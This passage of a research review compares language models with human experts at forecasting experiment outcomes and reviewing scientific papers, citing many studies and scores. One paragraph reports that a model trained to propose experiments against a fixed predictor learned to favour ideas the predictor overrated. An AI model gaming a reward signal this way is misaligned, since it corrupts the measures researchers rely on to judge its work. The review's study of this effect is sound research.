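The comparison with experts comes from a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments side by side. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results than in the first archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Treatments in a megastudy often share a goal, such as getting people vaccinated, so the differences between their effects are probably small and hard for anyone to predict.

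GPT-4 was also weaker at predicting how an effect differs between groups of people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* notes low correlations in the working paper for interactions with gender and ethnicity, and for experiments outside surveys. *The AI interviewer* describes similar results from Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A campaign could therefore get useful advice from such a simulation when choosing one message for everyone, but should trust it much less when choosing a different message for each group.

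*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. Predictions were worse for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But the experiments came from well-known economics papers, which a model may have seen in training, and there is no expert score to compare with the 78%.

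### GPT-4, researchers and students on the same study

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts by GPT-4 and 119 researchers on a single large project. The project's 7,665 participants, from 23 countries, rated a person who had reacted to an incident at work either with or without anger. They rated six traits, including competence, warmth and dominance. GPT-4 and the researchers forecast the effect of anger on each trait for each combination of the person's gender and the participant's, which made 24 effects in total. None of the results had been published.

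Lippert and colleagues asked each model for a full set of forecasts 50 times and averaged the usable answers. The averages correlated with the real effects at 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The researchers' averaged forecasts correlated at 0.87.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. The gender effects were small, so most of the variation was between the six traits, and it takes little expertise to guess that an angry person will seem less warm and more out of control. The researchers expected participants to judge angry women more harshly than angry men. That pattern did not reliably appear, but the researchers' forecasts still scored 0.87, so being wrong about gender, the main subject of the study, barely lowered the score. The difference between 0.87 and 0.89 is too small to matter in practice.

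Students at the University of Auckland made the same forecasts. Their average forecasts correlated with the results at 0.92 in one group and 0.84 in another, so they were as good as the experts on this measure. But they were much worse at predicting the sizes of the effects. The mean squared error of their pooled forecasts was 0.13 and 0.17 in the two groups, compared with 0.02 for the experts and 0.03 for GPT-4. GPT-4's low squared error is better evidence of its ability than its correlation, because squared error is the measure on which the experts did better than the students.

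Averaging forecasts also helped the researchers more than it helped GPT-4. The median correlation was 0.67 for a single researcher and 0.79 for a single run of GPT-4, but the gap almost disappeared when each side's forecasts were averaged. One weakness is that the people who wrote GPT-4's prompt already knew the results. They used only one prompt so that they couldn't pick the best of several.

The students could then revise their forecasts. One group of 116 could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while the other 107 could search the internet but not use a chatbot. The chatbot group's median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23, which was statistically significant, and the internet group's fell from 0.30 to 0.28, which was not significant. Lippert and colleagues compared the two improvements directly and found no significant difference, so the results don't show that the chatbot helped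 more than the internet did.

Even with the chatbot, the students were still far less accurate than GPT-4 alone, whose single forecasts had a median squared error of 0.09. Most of them probably had access to a chatbot that forecast better than they did but made little use of it. The chatbot may also have forecast less accurately in conversation than it did with the researchers' prompt.

### Physics, biology and chemistry

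*SciPredict* covers 405 experiments in 33 subfields of the natural sciences. The judge gets a description of the setup and the measurements, then predicts the outcome. Forty per cent of the questions are multiple choice. For 32%, the judge writes an answer, which a language model grades against criteria written by experts. The remaining 28% require a number that falls within a range set by an expert.

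The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts scored about 20%. Both results are poor, since guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score 10% to 13% if each of those questions had one right answer among three or four options. The best model's lead over the experts is also uncertain, because with 405 questions chance alone can move a score by about four percentage points in either direction, and the highest of 15 scores is likely to be partly luck.

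The expert baseline also has problems. About three quarters of the experts held doctorates. *SciPredict* describes careful matching of people to topics, but its table lists zoology as a speciality among the people who answered questions on quantum physics. The percentages it gives for the experts' backgrounds fit a group of 39 people, including seven physicists, and the physics questions span nine subfields. The experts scored only 8.8% in chemistry, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. Specialists in the exact topic of each experiment might have done considerably better.

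The models' accuracy rose by about 3 points on average when the question came with a list of relevant facts chosen by an expert, but it usually fell when the models wrote their own list first. Most models also benefited from being reminded of facts they could already state when asked, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference. The models seem to have had trouble judging which of the facts they knew mattered for the experiment.

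### Forecasts from study plans

More capable models have appeared since *SciPredict* selected its models, but their training data may include its 2025 papers. The training data for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 run to January 2026, and OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff at April 2026, so a fair test of these models needs newer results.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026, using only papers that came out after each model's cutoff. Without internet access, the models predicted the size of each effect from the plans that researchers had filed with public registries. Using these plans removes most of the problem with abstracts, since researchers normally write them before knowing the results. Vivalt could not fully rule out that some researchers had revised their plans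 after seeing results.

GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 of the papers. Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations, a unit that makes different outcomes comparable, and half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 of the reported effect. That sounds very accurate, but most of the effects were small to begin with. Comparing squared errors with those of simple rules is more informative:

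| Forecaster, on the same 21 papers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was about 40% lower than that of the better simple rule. The forecasts also seem less exaggerated than GPT-4's were in the survey experiments. On the same papers, the lines of best fit between forecasts and results had slopes of 0.86 for Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5, where 1 would mean the forecasts were the right size on average.

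Contamination is unlikely to explain the result. Vivalt removed each model's best-forecast papers one by one, up to half of the sample, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. Selection is a bigger concern. Of 14,103 questions generated from the plans, only 1,459 remained after matching with published results and later checks. The sample is also skewed towards detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better for longer plans.

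Vivalt's study has no human forecasters, so it can't show whether the newest models predict results better than economists do. It does weaken one objection to the earlier tests, because the models worked from documents whose authors mostly didn't know the results either.

### Why the scores differ so much

The four comparisons with human forecasters each required a different kind of answer, and they also differed in the score someone could get without expertise.

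| Test | Answer required | Score without expertise | Human forecasters | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Which of two abstracts is real | 50% | 63.4% | 81.4% |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Effect sizes, from simulated participants | r = 0 for random forecasts | Similar to GPT-4, when pooled | r = 0.85 |
| Lippert and colleagues | Sizes of 24 effects | r = 0.84 to 0.92 for pooled students | r = 0.87, when pooled | r = 0.89 for GPT-4 |
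| *SciPredict* | An option, a written answer or a number | About 10–13% | About 20% | 14–26% |

Question format accounts for part of the spread in results. When *SciPredict* replaced its multiple-choice questions with ones requiring written answers, nearly every model did worse on the same experiments. BrainBench is easier still because it offers only two options, one of which is usually the opposite of the truth. But experts may depend on answer options as much as models do, so format explains the low scores on *SciPredict* better than it explains why the models' lead over experts disappears.

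The tests are also scored differently. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, while the number questions in *SciPredict* require an answer within a narrow range around the true value. GPT-4's predictions for the survey experiments correlated strongly with the results but were systematically too large, so many might have fallen outside such a range. Scores of 0.85 on the survey experiments and 20% on *SciPredict* are therefore not evidence that models can predict how people behave but not how molecules do.

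Results may still be easier to predict in some fields than in others. Models train on an enormous amount of text about how people think and react, and even students can predict some results of psychology experiments. No comparable everyday knowledge helps predict the yield of a new catalyst. But the field can't fully explain the gap between BrainBench and *SciPredict*, since half of the *SciPredict* questions are about biology and 19 are about neuroscience.

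How much the question reveals about the result probably matters more. A BrainBench abstract includes everything except the true result, in the authors' words and with their framing. For *SciPredict*, experts wrote a new description of each experiment, and reviewers removed questions whose setup stated the answer. Survey experiments fall in between. The model gets exactly the material the participants saw, which contains no hint of the outcome but is nearly everything required to simulate the participants.

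Published results also tend to fit with earlier papers, partly because journals are more likely to accept results that do. A model that always favoured the conventional result would do well on BrainBench but miss surprising findings, which are often the most important. Luo and colleagues warn that if scientists drop studies because a model's prediction contradicts their own, they may lose the cases where the literature is wrong and the study would have been a breakthrough. In the survey experiments, GPT-4 did no worse on unpublished studies, which is some reassurance, but nobody has shown the same in neuroscience.

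### Knowing when a prediction is reliable

Models that are usually wrong could still be useful if their ratings showed which predictions to trust, but in *SciPredict* they did not. Models and experts rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence was no better a guide to their accuracy.

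This is the clearest advantage for human experts in any of these comparisons, but the 80% may come from a small number of questions. The experts' overall accuracy was about 20%, so they can't have given the top rating to much more than a fifth of the questions, and on most questions they recognised that they didn't know the answer.

On BrainBench, by contrast, the models' confidence did track their accuracy. One likely reason is that the two studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues used the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts, which they could calculate because the models were open, while *SciPredict* used the confidence the models reported. A model's internal probabilities can contain information that its stated confidence doesn't.

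Newer models may also be better at expressing uncertainty. Vivalt asked models for a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and for the oldest, GPT-5.1, it did so 65% of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so the width of a range partly indicated how hard the effect was to predict. These results don't show that the problem in *SciPredict* has gone away, because economics differs from chemistry and a range is easier to get right than a single answer.

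When experts in *SciPredict* considered a result predictable, the models were more often right about it too. The experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. A laboratory using models like these would do better to have its scientists decide which results are predictable and consult the model only about those.

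## Can models predict which machine-learning ideas will work?

Language models do better than chance at predicting which machine-learning ideas will work, and one system trained on past results scored higher than a small panel of experts. The newest general models can also forecast roughly how much an idea will change a score, but the main study of that harder task includes no human scores for comparison.

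Machine learning allows cleaner tests than most sciences because a researcher can code an idea, run it and get a score, sometimes within minutes. She can also test ideas that no journal would have published, including bad ones, so she isn't limited to a record of mostly successes. The scores are noisy and cover only the benchmark used, but nobody has to rewrite an abstract or grade a written answer.

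### Choosing between published methods

Wen and colleagues took their pairs of ideas from the results tables of conference papers on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. A language model extracted the goal, the methods and the scores, then summarised each method without its results. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, because differences in settings may affect scores from different papers. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The final collection had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

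The prediction system combines a search agent with a fine-tuned model, which is a general model trained further on examples of one task. The agent searches for earlier papers on similar methods or on components of the new method, then summarises them. In a trial on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without the agent and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. Summaries of abstracts alone lowered the score to 38.8%, apparently because they biased the model towards older ideas.

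Fine-tuning made a bigger difference, raising the score of GPT-4.1 with retrieval from about 52% to 77.0% on the full test. Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than guessing. That slightly understates their performance, because random guessing scores only 25% when a model has to answer correctly with the options in both orders. Because of this scoring rule, part of the gain may come from learning to ignore the order of the options.

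In the comparison with people, five researchers judged the pairs on each of five topics in language processing. About two thirds of them had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each judgment. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), while the researchers' majority vote got 22. If the two were equally good and made independent mistakes, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Taking only the best researcher on each topic gives 27 correct answers, but that figure is biased in the experts' favor because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones using the same pairs. This is decent evidence that these experts found the task very hard, but weaker evidence that the system is better than a good specialist.

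The unpublished ideas came from the Stanford projects. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the standard method it was meant to beat and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system judged 21 of them correctly (63.6%). A judge that consistently applied an irrelevant rule would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

### A small model trained on leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) examines whether this kind of prediction needs a large model. It uses 11,488 pairs built from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked methods by their scores on each benchmark. Each pair concerns one benchmark, whereas Wen and colleagues counted wins across several. The difference matters because a method can win on one benchmark and lose on another.

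They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1% under the same rule about both orders. GPT-5, a far larger model, scored 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The fine-tuned model was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the pairs with wider gaps, as expected if it had learned something about the size of the differences.

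GPT-5 had no training on the task, so the comparison shows the value of training on thousands of past outcomes. A fine-tuned GPT-5 might have done better still. The test also involves less forecasting than the title suggests. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training set and the test set, but the two sets cover the same years, so the model could learn from papers that came out after the ones it had to judge. Wen and colleagues split their pairs by date, which is closer to predicting the future.

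### Forecasting how much an idea will help

Knowing which of two ideas is better doesn't show whether the better one is worth the computer time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models for a number instead. They chose eight old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The tasks included identifying dog breeds from photographs and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they started with a working solution of middling quality.

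GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open model Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to the starting solution and two further changes to each of the four results. That gave 12 ideas per model per task, or 288 in total. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas. After excluding failed runs and unusable forecasts, 269 ideas remained.

To ensure a mix of good and bad outcomes, half of the prompts asked for a change that would improve the score, and half for a change that looked reasonable but would make it worse. The models often failed to produce the requested effect. When asked for improvements, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%.

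Five models then read the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact code change, and forecast the new score. To combine tasks with different metrics, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the score changes on that task, so an improvement of 1 is one standard deviation.

| Forecaster | R squared | Slope of forecast against actual change | Right direction |
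|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a worse score would get the direction right at most 57% of the time. All five models beat that. Their accuracy rose when the researchers left out very small changes, whose direction may depend on how the data happened to be split.

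One of the largest effects came from a task to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed using a data column that names the giver, if known. A named giver almost certainly means that the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75, while Kimi K3 forecast a decline. Opus 5.5 was badly wrong in another case. It forecast that a stronger penalty on large weights would make the dog-breed classifier worse by 1.29, but the score improved by 1.00.

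Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R squared was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so one or two extreme outcomes can change these figures a lot. Still, a good average score is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on a new task.

All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea changed the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had forecast about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Some underestimation is expected, because extreme results usually depend partly on factors that no forecaster could foresee. To interpret a forecast, a reader needs to know how large the actual change tends to be for a given forecast. The slope for predicting actual change from forecast change is R squared divided by the slope in the table, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5, so when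 it forecast a change of 1, the actual change averaged about 0.8. By this measure, its forecasts were somewhat too large, and the other four models' forecasts were more so.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the set-up distorted the results. When two models each coded the same idea, in a separate set of 66 ideas, their versions usually scored about the same, so the forecasts weren't mainly guesses about who would write the code. The models showed no detectable bias towards their own ideas. More reasoning helped the three strongest models, raising Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49, but made little difference to the other two.

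### What the top-ranked idea gains

Bansal and colleagues calculate that picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would yield about 70% of the best idea's gain. They assume that forecasts and actual gains follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. If a forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast, the idea's expected gain is r × z standard deviations above the average gain.

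Now take n ideas, and let m be the number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws exceeds the average, on average. The gains, measured in standard deviations above the average idea, are:

expected gain of the top-ranked idea = r × m

expected gain of the best idea = m

The ratio is r, the square root of R², so it is √0.49 = 0.70 for any number of ideas. For ten ideas, m is about 1.54, so the best idea would be about 1.54 standard deviations above average and the model's choice about 1.08.

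The 70% is measured relative to the average idea, which may itself lower the score. If the average idea lowered the score by 1 standard deviation, the best of ten would raise it by 0.54 standard deviations and the model's choice by 0.08. The calculation also depends on an R squared from a set where half the ideas were meant to fail. In a real project, people propose only ideas they hope will work, so the outcomes would probably vary less and be harder to tell apart.

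*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a research agent improves when a model chooses which of its programs to run. The agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, and the model picked one by comparing them in pairs. Over 20 tasks, with 24 hours on one graphics processor for each, the average score rose from 0.684 with random picks to 0.711 with the model's picks. Running every candidate and keeping the best at each step gave 0.748, with the extra time not counted against the 24 hours. The model's picks therefore achieved about two fifths of the gain from running every candidate. When the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729, even though the pilots used some of the 24 hours. Foster and colleagues had the model rank programs because they found its forecasts of actual scores unreliable.

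### What is missing without a human baseline

Bansal and colleagues didn't ask any people to make the forecasts, so their study can't show whether Opus 5.5 judges ideas better or worse than a machine-learning engineer, or even whether an R squared of 0.49 is a good score. An experienced Kaggle competitor might reach 0.7 or only 0.3. The highest possible score is also unknown because each idea ran only once, so some of the variation that Opus 5.5 failed to predict may be random noise.

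The experts' poor score in the study by Wen and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because those experts chose between published methods based on short summaries, while a forecaster here could read all the code and knew the current score. Jaffe and Sherburn also had models forecast the scores of experiments, including some that human researchers had proposed.

The tasks limit what the result shows. Each run had to finish within 15 minutes, so the experiments don't test judgment about training a large language model. The competitions are also old and public, so a model's training data may include discussions of which tricks worked on them. This could help the model even though the 288 experiments were new.

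### Research judgment or patterns in benchmark papers?

A fine-tuned model could score well because it has learned why methods work, or what winning methods tend to look like. For example, newer methods usually win, partly because a paper is hard to publish if its method loses to older ones. On the test pairs that Mule and colleagues used, always choosing the newer method, and choosing at random when both came from the same year, would score about 67%, which is higher than GPT-5's score. The descriptions leave out dates, but a model could infer a method's age from the techniques they mention.

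The fine-tuned model leaned towards newer methods. It was right on 84.9% of the pairs where the newer method won and 69.7% of those where the older one won. But a model that judged by age alone would have got nearly all of the second group wrong, so the fine-tuned model must have learned something else as well.

Wen and colleagues ran similar checks. Their system's accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer, and it held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that might bias the system, such as complexity or a narrow focus. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% when favouring the feature would have picked the winner and 68.5% when it wouldn't have, so the system had some biases but was often right despite them.

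Tests on other data are more informative, because patterns specific to one collection shouldn't help there. Mule and colleagues tested their models on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had built, and on newer leaderboards in fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

| Model | Language leaderboards | Other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
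|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on outcomes | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, also trained to give reasons | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

Mule and colleagues see these results as evidence that the skill transfers. The scores on the pairs from Wen and colleagues support this view, since those pairs came from different sources and shared no ideas with the training data, but the scores on other fields do not. The trained model led GPT-5 by 16 points on language tasks and had no lead elsewhere. Its rise from 3.6% to 45.7% is weak evidence of transfer, because a score of 3.6% means that the untrained model's choice nearly always depended on the order of the options. A model that learned only to ignore the order would score about 50%. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model patterns that hold across papers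 on similar subjects, with little sign of a general ability to recognize good ideas.

The models' stated reasons are no better evidence of understanding. One version trained by Mule and colleagues stopped writing reasons partway through training and still scored 72.7%. Another, the best on both outside tests, often relied on claims such as one idea being "more recent", even though the descriptions had no dates. In the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 48% after training on written reasoning, far below the version trained on outcomes alone.

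Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, compared forecasts of planned experiments with and without a model-written explanation. Across 336 cases, they could not confirm that the explanations made forecasts more accurate. On one set of molecular tasks, the explanations made repeated forecasts agree more closely, but the error stayed about the same. The error fell when the researchers supplied a correct explanation, so the forecasting model was able to use a good one.

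General models that are given past results in their prompt, without fine-tuning, show better signs of judgment. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,653 experiments from nine research set-ups, most of them about training language models. In five of the set-ups, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 rank changes it had not seen. The average correlation between its ranking and the true one was 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with results from the same set-up. A simple method that copied the results of the most similar past changes did worse in all five.

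In one case, most records from other set-ups suggested that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would help, so the simple method forecast an improvement of 0.018. But the target set-up already used Muon, and the change made the score worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had forecast that the score would worsen by 0.035, without seeing any past results. This is only one example, but copying similar cases could not have produced that answer. Still, *MLE-World*, a 2026 study that trained a model to predict the output of machine-learning programs, reports that simple statistics about each task predicted many of the scores.

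A predictor that works on existing ideas can also fail when another model is trained to get high forecasts from it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose experiments and rewarded it according to a predictor's forecasts. When the predictor's set of past results stayed fixed, its rankings of new proposals became worse than random, because the training favoured ideas that the predictor overrated. Running some of the top-rated proposals and adding the real results to the set largely prevented this. A laboratory that trains a model against such forecasts would therefore have to keep running some of the experiments.

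## How do models compare with human reviewers of finished papers?

Models can find many of the errors in finished papers, and scientists rate their individual criticisms about as highly as those of good human reviewers. Models' verdicts also agree with human verdicts about as well as human verdicts agree with each other. But that is a low standard, and one well-documented automated reviewer meets it even though it accepts about half of the papers a conference rejected.

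Reviewing is easier than forecasting in one way, because the reviewer can read the results. The reviewer has to find faults, write comments the authors can use, and judge whether the paper is good enough to publish. Skill at one of these doesn't guarantee skill at the others, so a reviewer who spots a wrong sign in a proof may not know whether the theorem matters.

### Finding faults

The simplest way to test fault-finding is to plant errors in papers and count how many a model catches. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught 30. Different systems caught different errors, so together they found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement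 that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

A high hit rate is less useful if it comes with many false alarms. In the run that caught 71 errors, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments were probably right, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak did not check them. *SciReview*, a test in which experts insert errors into research texts, reports that GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but only 10% under a rule that disqualifies any run with a false alarm. The rule is harsh, since nobody would throw out a human review over one mistaken point. Still, the drop means most of the errors GPT-5.4 found came from runs with at least one false alarm.

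Weaker models can be useless for telling sound papers from unsound ones. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, flagged such errors in over 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers make, so other tests use real mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a set of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time found about 21% of them. Google researchers later tested their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on the set's 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's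 Paper Assistant Tool*). PAT divides a paper into segments, uses more computing on the harder ones and merges the resulting reports. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the earlier 21%, which covered many other kinds of error and used stricter scoring. The two figures differ by ten errors. Jayaram and colleagues also tested their own tool and didn't report the number of false alarms on these papers, although they explain why that number matters. If each run of a model lists ten possible problems and has a one-in-ten chance of including a critical error, someone has to check about 100 claims to find one critical error.

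Authors tried an earlier version of PAT before submitting papers to STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, and ICML, a machine-learning conference. More than 90% of survey respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML called it mostly or entirely factual. A common complaint was that the tool declared correct proofs incorrect. An author who knows the proof can often dismiss such a claim quickly, so the tool can be useful to her despite its mistakes. But an editor who relied on the tool alone to reject papers could reject some whose proofs are correct.

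Neither Litvak nor Jayaram and colleagues had people search for the same errors. The published errors got past the original reviewers, but they can't serve as a human comparison because the errors that reviewers do catch seldom reach print. PAT's result is evidence that a model can find mistakes that people missed, but it doesn't show that the model would miss fewer mistakes than people overall.

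### Forty-five scientists mark the reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct comparison of AI and human criticisms. It uses 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, almost all from *Nature Communications*, and their original human reviews. Three AI agents reviewed the same version of each manuscript that the human reviewers had seen. The agents could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publisher's own sites. Kim and colleagues split all the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, and 45 scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating them.

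The scientists marked whether each criticism was correct. They then rated how significant each correct criticism was and, if it had at least some significance, marked whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism counted as fully positive if it was correct, got the highest significance rating and had enough evidence. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

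| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

Between 14% and 18% of the models' criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer and 21% for the worst. This is a weakness, but many human reviewers share it.

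Some of the models' false alarms came from careless reading. In one case, Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air quality for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, even though the paper described the correction and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agents lose such details when they have to summarise a long set of files to keep working.

### Writing useful comments

Early studies compared models' comments with human reviewers' comments. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) did this for GPT-4. More than half of GPT-4's comments on papers from *Nature* journals matched a comment by at least one human reviewer, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models show potential to provide feedback on research papers*. Liang and colleagues also sent GPT-4's feedback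 to 308 researchers. Of these, 57.4% found it helpful and 82.4% considered it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025).

Overlap between a model's comments and a human reviewer's is weak evidence of insight, because some comments apply to almost any paper. If a model's review of every machine-learning paper included a request for more comparisons, that request would often match a human reviewer's comment. Being more useful than some human reviewers is also a low standard.

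By the stricter standard that Kim and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 did better than the top-rated human reviewer, and the other two models did about as well as that reviewer. But the study limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews had no limit and averaged about nine. On this measure, the limit is at least as likely to have helped the models as hurt them, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. A human reviewer who lists three serious problems and then six typos gets a lower percentage than one who stops after the serious problems, even though mentioning the typos does no harm. In total, the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so the humans made about twice as many useful criticisms.

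A later test suggests that the models could have made more good criticisms than the limit of five per paper allowed. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit to 15, GPT-5.4 averaged about seven, and the share rated fully positive stayed near 95%. However, a model rather than scientists rated these criticisms, and 95% is far above the share that the scientists rated fully positive for any human or model reviewer.

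The scientists in the main study also knew which reviewers were AI and which were human, since the survey asked them to compare the two. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, so a criticism's importance is partly a matter of opinion.

Models and people also differ in what they comment on. Kim and colleagues estimate that one AI reviewer raises 27% of the points in a human review, about the same as a second human reviewer (26%). About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of these were correct, so adding a model to a panel brings in new points. Replacing the whole panel with models would work less well, because criticisms from two different models made the same point in about 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two people.

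The scientists' written remarks help explain the differences. They praised the models for checking statistics and reading the submitted code. One scientist admitted to not checking code regularly because it would take too much time. The most common complaint was that the models didn't know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper had not released everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but a specialist would know that experiments at CERN keep much of that material internal.

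### The AAAI pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviews, which took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI system assessed each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

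Authors and committee members completed 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review, and rated their agreement with statements from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine measures. The largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three measures, respondents found AI reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

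These ratings probably overstate the quality of the AI reviews somewhat. The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-written. A human review also came with a score that could get the paper rejected, so some authors may have rated it lower out of resentment, and authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. But resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. Length may have helped the AI reviews too. Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judging reviews were strongly biased by how long the reviews were, and respondents at AAAI complained that the AI reviews were too long.

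In the written feedback, the most common criticism specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents also mentioned nitpicking, misreadings and a shallow grasp of particular fields. A separate test with planted flaws gives some support to the main complaint. The system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of the flaws in significance. An earlier stage had detected some of the flaws in significance, but the final review left them out.

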